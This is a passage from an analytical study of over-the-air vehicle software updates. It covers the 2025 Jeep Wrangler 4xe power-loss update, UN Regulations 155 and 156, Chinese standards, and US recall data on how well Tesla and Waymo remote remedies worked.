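Jeep sent out the update on Friday 10 October, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* (Bell, 2025). *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update* (Jalopnik, 2025) quotes an owner who installed the update one morning and lost power at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a motorway later that day. The owner reached the hard shoulder and restarted the car, but it soon failed again.

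Bell described the update as one for the infotainment system. A Jeep representative wrote that it was for the telematics box, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) confirms this. In the report, FCA US explained that incomplete communication between the telematics box and the hybrid control processor could make the processor reset. A reset on the road could cut drive power without warning. FCA US left the field for the cause blank, so the report doesn't identify what was wrong with the new software. As of 15 October, the company knew of no crashes or injuries.

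The usual installation checks would probably have missed this fault. The update came from Jeep, so it would have passed a signature check. A self-test of the telematics box alone could also have passed, because the failure appeared in a different unit. NHTSA's *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025) lists the defect under the hybrid power control unit, although FCA US had changed the software of the telematics box. Shadow running might have missed the fault too, since a shadow copy does not normally send messages to other units. The most direct test would have been to connect the real units, install the update and drive.

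A small first stage would very probably have caught this fault too. It appeared soon after installation, so catching it depended more on the number of cars than on the miles they drove. By 14 October, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints. FCA US identified 24,238 affected cars from its update records. If each complaint came from a different car, at least 0.8% had failed. By the same rule of three, fewer than 400 cars would have given a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In its bulletin on the spring update, FCA US had promised a phased release but didn't say how large any phase would be. The faulty October software apparently reached about 24,000 cars before Jeep cancelled it that evening, whatever phasing FCA US used.

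The cancellation came too late for cars that had already downloaded the update. Jeep's representative told owners that the company had no way to remove it from those cars, even if the installation prompt had not yet appeared. An expiry date can partly solve this problem. If permission to install lasts one day, as Uptane suggests for the Director's records, and the car checks it again just before installing, the car will reject a package left over from the day before. Owners who install the update within the day are still unprotected.

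Jeep sent out a fix after 6 pm on Saturday 11 October. The car had to be switched on for at least 10 minutes with good mobile coverage, but the owner did not have to approve anything. Bell wrote that the fix restored the previous version, and Hurd's *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (2025) reported that reverting fixed the problem. In the recall report, however, FCA US called its interim measure "an update to the backend policy", which sounds more like a change on its servers. These may be two descriptions of the same action or two separate ones. The Drive's *Jeep Wrangler 4xe Owners Still Waiting for Answers* explained that owners could not easily check, because the version number on the car's screen stayed the same. A week after the update, many owners whose cars had been towed to dealers still did not have them back.

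FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), a notice to dealers dated 23 October, halted sales of the affected cars. The interim fix had taken about a day. However, the final remedy was still under development when FCA US posted interim letters to owners on 20 November, almost six weeks after the update, according to *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), a copy of NHTSA's record.

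## What vehicle cybersecurity and update rules require

Jeep did not need permission to send the update that cut the power of its hybrids. US law lets carmakers certify their own vehicles and relies on recalls to correct mistakes. The EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which a government authority examines a design before the maker may sell it. Wireless updates complicate type approval because a car whose design was approved in 2024 may be running quite different software two years later.

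UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers vehicle cybersecurity, and Regulation 156 (UN, 2021), which took effect in January 2021, covers software updates. Both require an authority to examine the maker's organisation as well as the car. VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK approval authority, calls them audit-based because the authority assesses management systems and interviews the people involved. According to VCA, the EU has applied Regulation 155 to new vehicle types since July 2022. The EU applied Regulation 156 from the same date to makers whose updates change approved features of cars already on the road, and extended it to all new types in July 2024.

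### Regulation 155 on cybersecurity

Before a carmaker can get approval for a vehicle type, it needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find, rate and treat the risk of attack. The certificate lasts at most three years. The processes must cover development, production and the period after production until no vehicle of that type is still in use.

The maker then assesses the risks to each vehicle type and must consider every threat listed in Annex 5 of the regulation. Several of these threats concern updates and remote commands.

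| Threat | What could happen | Defence named in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| An employee abuses access to the maker's servers | An insider uses the servers to attack cars | Security controls that minimise the risk of insider attack |
| An attacker replays an old message | A control unit goes back to older software | The vehicle checks that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Someone alters the software before the update process starts | A correctly run update installs corrupt software | Secure update procedures |
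| A thief gets the software provider's keys | The car accepts an invalid update | Security controls for storing keys |
| An attacker overloads the update server or network | Cars miss a critical update | Server security, and recovery measures for an outage |
| Someone manipulates a remote function, such as an immobiliser | An outsider controls whether the car can start | Security controls on systems with remote access |

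The defence against replayed messages, a check of authenticity and integrity, may not detect an old software version, because that version carries a genuine signature. The car also needs something like Uptane's release counter. An authority could insist on one under the regulation, which requires the maker to find another measure if a listed one is not sufficient for the risk.

The measure for protecting remote functions is even more general. "Security controls" could mean one password or the approval of several managers. No measure in the annex specifically limits how many cars a single command can affect, or requires a car to check whether it is moving before carrying it out.

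After approval, the maker must continually monitor for attacks and vulnerabilities, including in cars that customers already own. If a vulnerability needs a response, the maker must mitigate it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. At least once a year, the maker must report new attacks to the authority and confirm that its defences still work. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate, which may also end the type approval. Yearly reports can reveal trends but would not help during a false shutdown order, when the maker may have only minutes to react.

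The monitoring that Regulation 155 requires concerns cyberattacks, so the regulation does not oblige the maker to look for other faults, such as perception software failing to recognise a stopped lorry because it was poorly trained.

Regulation 155 treats the remote link to a vehicle as a hazard, as do those who want remote power kept small, but it addresses the hazard differently. Ruter wanted to put its own staff between the Chinese maker and the Oslo buses, whereas the regulation makes the maker responsible for securing the link and assessing the risk from its own employees. A bus could therefore meet every requirement even if its maker could still stop it remotely.

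### What a maker must settle before it releases an update

Regulation 156 also requires a certificate, in this case for a software update management system, and again for up to three years. The maker must have processes for answering these questions about every update, and must keep records for the authority:

- Which cars is the update for, and is it compatible with the hardware and software they were last known to have?
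- Which other systems depend on the one it changes?
- Does it affect a type-approved system, or any of the parameters that the authority used to approve it?
- Does it add, alter or enable a function, or disable one that legislation defines, so that the approval documents or test results no longer fit the car?
- Does it affect any other system that the car needs for safe and continued operation?

The answers determine who has to agree to the release. An update that changes an approved feature needs an extension of the approval or a new one, as Zastrow (2021) explained in a presentation for Stellantis, Jeep's owner. The maker can release other updates without new approval. Approval before release therefore covers only part of a car's software, and the maker first decides which updates need it.

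Updates to learned software are difficult to sort. If engineers change the maximum steering force, they can see which test results the change affects. If they retrain a neural network, millions of numbers change, and the car may behave differently in a scene that no approval test included, even if the approval documents still describe the system correctly. Under the regulation, a maker must determine whether the old test results still "cover the vehicle". For a retrained network, it can do that properly only by running many of the tests again.

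The same questions apply when a maker uses an update to disable something. If switching off faulty perception software also disabled automatic emergency braking, which the EU requires in new cars, the maker would have removed a function on which the approval depends. That may still be the right decision, but the maker would have to record the effect and take the matter to the authority. Disabling the software through a change on the maker's own servers could fall outside this process, because Regulation 156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including changes to settings, and a server-side change may involve no package.

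These rules might not have required an authority to review the Jeep update either, because it changed the telematics box, and a maker could reasonably have concluded that this affected no approved system. However, the regulation would have required the maker to identify the systems that depend on the telematics box. Doing this carefully would have led engineers to test the box together with the hybrid control processor. A maker that did it carelessly could have completed the paperwork and still released an update that made the cars lose power.

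### Conditions for installation

Regulation 156 requires a sufficiently charged battery and sets further conditions for some updates. If installing an update while driving might be unsafe, the maker must ensure that the car cannot be driven during installation and that the driver cannot use any function that would interfere. Some updates need skilled work afterwards, such as recalibrating a sensor, and these may be installed over the air only if a suitably skilled person is present or in control of the process. This is important for a car that steers by camera, because correct software can misjudge where the lane is if the camera is badly aligned.

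The maker must also be able to tell the user beforehand what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the maker must be able to report whether the update succeeded. Regulation 156 does not require the user's consent, so it gives owners and operators a right to information about an update but no right to refuse it. The regulation also defines "vehicle user" broadly enough to include the maker's own employees.

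### The software identification number

An authority that approved one version of the software needs a way to recognise it later. Regulation 156 uses the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN) for this, where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. An RXSWIN for Regulation 79, on steering, would identify all the software relevant to steering approval, even if it is spread over several control units.

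The maker keeps a register of the software versions each RXSWIN covers, and their hashes, before and after every update. An inspector can plug a reader into the car's diagnostic port, read the RXSWIN and look it up. If the car does not store an RXSWIN, the maker must declare the software versions to the authority, and the inspector reads those from the port instead.

The maker has to change the RXSWIN only if the new software leads to an extended or new approval. Two versions of a lane-keeping program can therefore have the same RXSWIN even if only one has a dangerous bug. An inspector checking whether a car has gone back to the older version would need the individual version numbers or hashes.

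### Failed updates and bad updates

The clause of Regulation 156 that comes closest to requiring rollback applies only to over-the-air updates. The maker must ensure either that the vehicle can restore its systems to their previous version after a "failed or interrupted" update, or that it can be placed into a safe state. Zastrow's presentation listed only the ability to restore, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

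If an update to the braking unit fails, a car with a spare partition can return to the old software and the owner can drive to work, but a car without one might not shift out of Park. The regulation defines a safe state in terms of unreasonable risk, so a car locked in a driveway arguably qualifies. People who want machines to keep working would choose to restore the old version, but the clause does not commit regulators to that view because the safe-state option allows immobilisation.

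The clause does not define "failed", but the surrounding text suggests that it refers to installation. Regulation 156 defines executing an update as installing and activating it, and requires that the user be able to find out after execution whether the update succeeded or failed, so the result must be knowable at that point. In this sense, an update to a perception program is successful if it installs correctly, even if the program misses a cyclist three weeks later. The Jeep update was also successful in this sense for any owner whose car installed it and drove off normally.

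Nothing in the regulation's specifications requires a maker to reverse such an update. Several provisions come near:

- The maker must confirm that the update passed verification and validation. This duty falls before release, and the regulation does not extend it to what happens on the road.
- The maker must record the configuration of approved systems before and after each update. The record makes a rollback easier to prepare, but the maker has no obligation to carry one out.
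- The maker must be able to give authorities information for market surveillance and recalls. This assumes that some other law will compel the recall.
- The authority may withdraw the maker's certificate. That would put pressure on the company without changing any software in a customer's car.

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to act after release, but only against cyber threats, and it lets them choose how. It also lists replay attacks that downgrade software among those threats, so a manufacturer that wants to allow rollback must be able to tell its own commands from an intruder's.

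Regulation 156 imposes no general duty to monitor how updated software performs and to act when it performs badly. Type-approval countries have to get that duty from recall law and from the rules for particular driving systems. This omission is more serious than the lack of a duty to reverse every harmful update, because a restriction or a new fix may be safer than the previous version.

### The 01 series and the proposals of 2026

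In November 2025 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes these rules, adopted the 01 series of amendments to Regulation 156. Of the 43 parties present, 42 voted in favour and none against, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rulemaking. The site says the amendments update the provisions on RXSWIN, a software identification number. A draft from April 2024 would have made the number mandatory and let countries stop registering new vehicles without it by 2028, but GlobalAutoRegs lists this as a proposal, not as the adopted text. The site also says certificates must now name the series under which an authority issued them, because the new requirements may force a maker to change its management system.

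UN amendments enter into force unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025). An amendment from the same November session, to another regulation, took effect on 4 June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs).

Most of the proposals that followed in 2026 concern identification and administration. One plan would add software provisions to more than a dozen regulations, including those on braking, steering and driver assistance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A maker could then seek separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already registered, which could help with repairs to older cars whose hardware the newest version may not support. In February 2026, the carmakers' association OICA doubted that RXSWIN provisions in every regulation would add much and warned of circular references to Regulation 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The plan was still under discussion in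 September, when the working party on automated vehicles put an amended version on the agenda of its next session (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*).

In March 2026, Germany proposed that the same authority should certify a carmaker's management system and approve its cars. It had found a case in which authorities in two countries split these tasks, which it saw as an enforcement problem. The UK replied that the change would have huge consequences for makers that deal with several authorities, but in May it joined Germany, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in submitting a proposal on the subject. The split matters for remote shutdown because an authority that finds a dangerous update in a car it approved may have no power over the certificate of the company that sent the update.

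None of these proposals, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises them, would oblige a maker to reverse a successful update that proves dangerous.

### What the rules for automated driving add

The forum approved rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and these will become UN Regulation 185. The United Nations circulated the draft in July. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, so it is not in force in early December 2026.

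The draft United Nations rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the maker's safety management, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service, one of their drafters told the forum, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. It suits learned software better than a fixed test does, because a retrained network can pass the old test and still fail in situations the test doesn't cover. If an update undermines part of the argument, the maker can see which evidence it has to renew.

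In-service monitoring also partly fills the gap in Regulations 155 and 156. It covers safety in general, so it would include a driverless car that repeatedly misreads construction zones, even if no attacker was involved. The accompanying guidance lists the occurrences makers should report, with thresholds, according to GlobalAutoRegs. EU law already requires makers of driverless vehicles to report data from vehicles in use to the approval authority. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) also has a section on monitoring driver assistance.

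An authority can use such reports as grounds to withdraw a function from a whole fleet. The draft also requires a fallback for when the system cannot continue, as does the older Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. A car can meet these requirements only if some of its software keeps working. The new rules therefore draw on the first two views.

The drafters have left some work on updates for later. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* reports that in November 2025 the UK proposed deleting a paragraph on the validation of software updates. It also reports that by spring 2026 the drafting group's list of further work included "system updates and thresholds", with the deactivation of automated driving among the existing items to amend or improve. These provisions would determine how a manufacturer should switch off a driverless system.

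### Engineering standards

Regulators state what a maker must achieve, and industry standards describe how engineers can organise the work. VCA says that Regulation 155 corresponds closely to ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering, and that the nearest equivalent to Regulation 156 is ISO 24089, on software update engineering. ISO/SAE 21434 is particularly useful for supplier contracts, because only the carmaker can obtain approval under Regulation 155 and it must answer for weaknesses in the parts it buys.

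The UN's interpretation document for Regulation 156 refers to ISO 24089 to make audits more uniform, but its guidance is not mandatory. A company can follow both standards and still fail to get approval. The standards are neutral among the three views, since an engineer can follow them whether or not the design includes a fleet-wide off switch.

### China's standards and notices

China has put similar requirements into mandatory national standards. GB 44495-2024 covers vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 covers software updates. The government published both in August 2024, and they have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. Types that were already approved have until 1 January 2028 to comply.

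Chinese regulators have gone further than the UN in supervising individual updates. In April 2022, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told makers to file over-the-air updates with it before release. Updates that changed approved technical characteristics needed supporting evidence, and those involving automated driving at Level 3 or above needed the ministry's approval. In February 2025, the ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees recalls, issued a notice tightening control of driver assistance and its updates. The notice barred makers from sending unfiled updates and treated an update that fixes a safety defect as a recall. At a meeting in April 2025, a few weeks after a fatal crash of a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance, the ministry told carmakers to test such systems fully.

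Another mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems. China published it on 30 July 2026 and will apply it to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes while doing so, a requirement that favours keeping the system working.

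China's system gives the state the most power. Filing gives officials a list of what makers have changed, which would help them withdraw a faulty function from a whole fleet. It also partly addresses the worry about makers acting alone, but the power to check them belongs to a ministry rather than to the owner or the bus operator.

### Approval first or correction afterwards

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal standards and does not need NHTSA's approval for an update. If it determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must normally report the defect within five working days and provide a free remedy. It also may not knowingly disable equipment that a federal standard requires. Because updates need no approval, a carmaker can switch off dangerous lane-keeping software the day it discovers the problem and file the recall papers later, but Jeep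 was also able to send out its faulty update.

The cost of waiting for approval depends on what the update does. In the earlier example of 100,000 cars waiting for a repair, every day of delay costs 0.4 crashes on average. If a review takes $d$ days, has a probability $q$ of catching a dangerous fault that the maker missed, and would thereby prevent $H$ crashes, it prevents more crashes than it causes only if

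$$qH > 0.4\,d.$$

Delaying a repair by four weeks for review results in about 11 crashes that the repair would have prevented. If one repair in a hundred contains a serious fault that the reviewers would find, that fault would have to cause more than 1,100 crashes to justify the wait. Delaying an update that adds a feature and repairs nothing causes no crashes, so even a modest chance of catching a fault makes the review worthwhile.

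Regulation 156 requires makers to submit an update to the authority if it affects the approval, and has no faster route for urgent repairs. A maker can reduce the harm from waiting by switching off the defective function, provided that drivers can cope without it and that switching it off does not itself need approval.

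## Do remote remedies fix the defect? The recall record

The US practice of correcting bad updates by recall works only if the corrections work. A wireless repair can fail because some cars never install it, or because it leaves the cars that do install it no safer than before.

Reach, $r$, is the share of recalled cars that get the new software. Effect, $e$, is the share of the hazard that the software removes from a car that has it. If the cars are otherwise alike, the hazard across the fleet falls by $r \times e$. A wireless repair that reaches 99% of cars but removes a tenth of the hazard from each lowers the fleet's hazard by about 10%. A workshop repair that reaches 73% of cars and removes nine-tenths lowers it by about 66%. Makers have to report reach every quarter, but hardly anyone publishes figures for effect.

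### How many cars get the software

In its annual report on recalls, NHTSA (2026) added up the vehicles in recalls that makers remedied partly or fully over the air.

| Year | Vehicles in recalls with an OTA remedy | All vehicles recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.96 million | 28.9 million | 7% |
| 2022 | 5.23 million | 31.0 million | 17% |
| 2023 | 2.68 million | 34.8 million | 8% |
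| 2024 | 6.79 million | 29.4 million | 23% |
| 2025 | 4.40 million | 29.3 million | 15% |

The share varies widely from year to year because a few very large recalls dominate it. Tesla accounted for 96% of the OTA total in 2023 and 75% in 2024, but only 15% in 2025, when Ford contributed more than half. The totals also count a car again each time its maker recalls it. Tesla's 2024 figure is 5.1 million, although its December 2023 recall covered nearly every US Tesla with automated steering and involved only 2.03 million cars. Robotaxi companies do not appear in the OTA figures. Waymo files its recalls as equipment recalls, and NHTSA's OTA table lists only carmakers.

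A car enters these totals when its maker files the recall, whether or not it ever gets the update. NHTSA tracks installation through completion rates, which averaged 73.4% for 2024 vehicle recalls. It gives no separate average for OTA remedies, but the quarterly reports on individual recalls give some indication. In NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla reported that 90% of the 2,031,220 cars in its December 2023 recall had the remedy by the end of March 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025. Another Tesla recall, over software that may fail to detect an unlatched bonnet, had reached 99.3% by mid-2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

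Comparing two Tesla recalls with a national average somewhat overstates the advantage of wireless repair. NHTSA has found that completion also depends on the car's age, its maker, the faulty component and how long owners wait for a remedy. The count of remedied cars also includes any that needed no repair. Still, a gap of 25 percentage points is large. If wireless repairs reach 98.8% of cars and workshop repairs reach 73.4%, a wireless repair need only be about 74% as effective per car to remove the same amount of hazard from the fleet.

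Wireless delivery can be slow too. More than three months after Tesla filed the recall, about 209,000 cars still lacked the remedy. Sometimes the maker has no final remedy to deliver. The Jeep Wrangler 4xe recall was still on NHTSA's list of recalls without an available remedy in February 2026, four months after the faulty update. By comparison, makers had a final remedy ready within 60 days for nearly 80% of the vehicle recalls filed between 2021 and 2025.

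### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 Autopilot recall is the best-documented case of a wireless remedy that reached nearly all the affected cars and may have done little. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead. NHTSA had opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using Autosteer were involved in 11 incidents with stationary emergency vehicles.

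In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators described reviewing 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They set aside many of them, for example because another driver was at fault, and most of the rest fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, 13 of them fatal, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path.
- In 145, the car lost grip, for instance on a wet road, and left its lane.
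- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off Autosteer by nudging the wheel, without noticing, while the cruise control kept the car moving.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of them, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten or more. Among 135 incidents with usable data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention, and called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing a weak check on driver attention with a system that would operate almost anywhere.

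The defect was therefore partly in people's behaviour, which an update can influence but cannot rewrite. Tesla's remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

1. Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With that setting on, nudging the wheel cancels the cruise control as well as the steering, so the car slows and the driver notices.
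2. Away from motorways, the car demanded more attention as it approached traffic lights and stop signs.
3. It checked the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
4. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week, an automatic disablement aimed at one person.
5. On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warning text became larger and moved higher on the screen.

On 25 April 2024, less than five months after Tesla filed the recall, the agency opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) explains that investigators had already found 20 crashes of cars with the remedy installed. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident, so all three of the old patterns were still occurring.

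When NHTSA's engineers tested the remedy with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the sequence of driver warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars that got the remedy over the air, and a driver could switch it on or off while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer checks made after Autopilot came on, and the period over which they applied. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Koopman said Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

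The 20 crashes are only limited evidence against the remedy, because a remedy can reduce crashes without preventing all of them. NHTSA's supplementary analysis put 216 crashes from the year to August 2023 in the same three groups, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes between the recall and the query come to between four and five a month, a drop of about three-quarters. But the later count was preliminary and covered a period when cars were still installing the update, and nobody outside Tesla knows how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. The crashes prove that the remedy did not eliminate the hazard, but they don't show how much of it remains. The test of the warnings is better evidence against the remedy because it does not depend on mileage, though it covers only a blocked camera.

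NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing figures in May 2024. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, so no public version exists. In August 2024, the agency gave Tesla more time for part of its answer (NHTSA, 2024). It does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the query. During that time, nearly every car in the recall has counted as remedied.

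### Braking complaints that faded

In another Tesla case, by contrast, an update seems to have helped. Owners of the Model 3 and Model Y complained that their cars braked for no reason, and NHTSA opened an evaluation of 695,000 cars in 2022. Tesla sent out an update early that year. Reports fell from 300 when the evaluation began to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026), a Chinese news item on the closure. NHTSA closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

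A fall of that size over four years is hard to attribute to chance, and the update, or later ones, probably caused most of it. The number of cars under evaluation was fixed, so growing sales cannot distort the trend. If a tenth of the original reports had been about a fault that the software still had, we would expect more than three reports in half a year. Part of the fall may have other causes, since owners lose interest in complaining, especially once a story leaves the news, and some of the cars will have changed hands or left the road.

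A closed investigation does not always show that a remedy made failures rarer. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA also ended an inquiry into failing power steering in Teslas, citing the company's recall, which used a remote software fix. The agency was satisfied that a remedy existed, but Quartz gives no figures on whether steering failures became rarer afterwards.

### Waymo's school-bus fix

Robotaxis are a cleaner test of remote remedies because Waymo owns every car it recalls and can update all of them. Close to 100% of the recalled cars get the remedy, so if a hazard persists, the remedy itself is inadequate.

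Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that an earlier software update caused the school-bus defect. The company designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing.

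The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company sent a fix to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November rather than wait for the next scheduled release. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, after the work was complete. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Few recalls could be faster or reach a larger share of the affected cars.

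Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the company said it had updated the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had counted five more incidents in November. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) put the district's total at 24 by mid-January, with the latest on 12 January. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix was complete.

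Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If 60% of the incidents fell in 40 school weeks after the fix and 40% in the nine weeks before it, the weekly rate would have dropped by about two-thirds. The real split is unknown because NHTSA has kept the total out of the public filing, as *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). A citation requires a witness or a camera, so the absence of citations is only moderately good evidence that the cars now stop.

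The later incidents may also have a different cause. Waymo's remedy stopped its software from prioritising traffic flow over staying stopped, which would not help if a car never recognised the stop arm. Waymo would then have fixed the defect it described, but children getting off the bus would still face the hazard. NHTSA's query is meant to determine both what caused the incidents after the remedy and whether the remedy was adequate. Under Koopman's situation-by-situation standard, neither a lower rate nor a new cause would excuse the remaining incidents.

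### Floods, smoke and closed lanes

The robotaxi companies filed several more software recalls in 2026.

| Filed | Hazard | Vehicles | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Waymo cars slow down for deep water on faster roads but drive into it | 3,791 | Not repaired at filing. Waymo limited where and when the cars drove |
| June | Waymo cars enter closed motorway construction zones | 3,871 | Updated from 16 June. Similar incidents from October |
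| July | Smoke may confuse Zoox cars | Not known | No public evidence either way |
| November | Waymo cars enter closed motorway lanes | 4,488 | An update on 6 November did not stop it. New remedy in development |
| November | Waymo cars do not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Too recent to tell |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and carried on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from such roads when flooding was likely. These limits reached all the affected cars at once, but the driving software still had the fault. NHTSA told Waymo to amend its filing because the filing did not describe a final remedy.

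Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software because smoke might confuse its cars (Campbell, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*, July 2026).

The construction-zone recalls are the clearest case of a hazard recurring. Six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into motorway works, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Waymo restricted motorway driving there while it prepared countermeasures. Seven more incidents followed in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The article counts the June recall as Waymo's sixth.

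Waymo's notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gave two causes. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone. At other times it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", and entered the closed area to avoid something else. In the school-bus fault, too, one sensible aim overrode another. Engineers can correct the balance for scenes they have studied, but the same two aims may still conflict in others.

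Waymo began sending out its software remedy on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a recall database entry. The remedy was supposed to let a car detect that it was in a construction zone and to keep it from entering one. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed motorway lanes at least eight more times, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and within days three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every four or five days, so three more within days gives no sign of improvement.

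California barred the cars from its motorways that month, and Waymo then took its whole US fleet off motorways (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). On 19 November the company filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said that the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a remedy (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

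Waymo could argue that the June and November recalls concern different defects, since a car's sensors register a fully closed construction zone and a single closed lane on an open motorway differently. On that view, the company has a series of completed or pending repairs. But the danger to road workers is similar in both cases. Waymo's cars drove into closed roads or lanes over a period of seven months, and by late November the company had no remedy that worked. This supports keeping a function off until somebody outside the company has checked the repair. It does not show that the whole fleet should be parked after every failed fix, because the problem occurred on motorways and most of Waymo's service is on ordinary streets.

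### What recall records leave out

Some repairs never enter the recall record. While NHTSA was investigating Autopilot, Tesla released updates to reduce crashes on slippery roads and in high-speed turn lanes, and the agency asked why the company had left them out of the recall. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reported that Tesla also sent out six updates to Smart Summon, which lets an owner move an empty car by phone, before NHTSA closed its inquiry into that feature. The recall record could make remote remedies look worse or better than they are, depending on whether these unrecorded repairs usually work, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

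Crash counts are incomplete as well. The crash reports Tesla receives wirelessly are mostly for crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A car also needs mobile coverage and an undamaged antenna to report a crash. An update that made serious crashes minor could therefore lower the count without preventing any crashes.

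Even a perfect count needs mileage beside it. Waymo knows how far its cars drive, but it gave no mileage in its school-bus or flood filings. And the numbers of events are often too small to settle much. If a fleet has $a$ crashes before an update and $b$ after it, over the same distance, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio $b/a$ is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}}.$$

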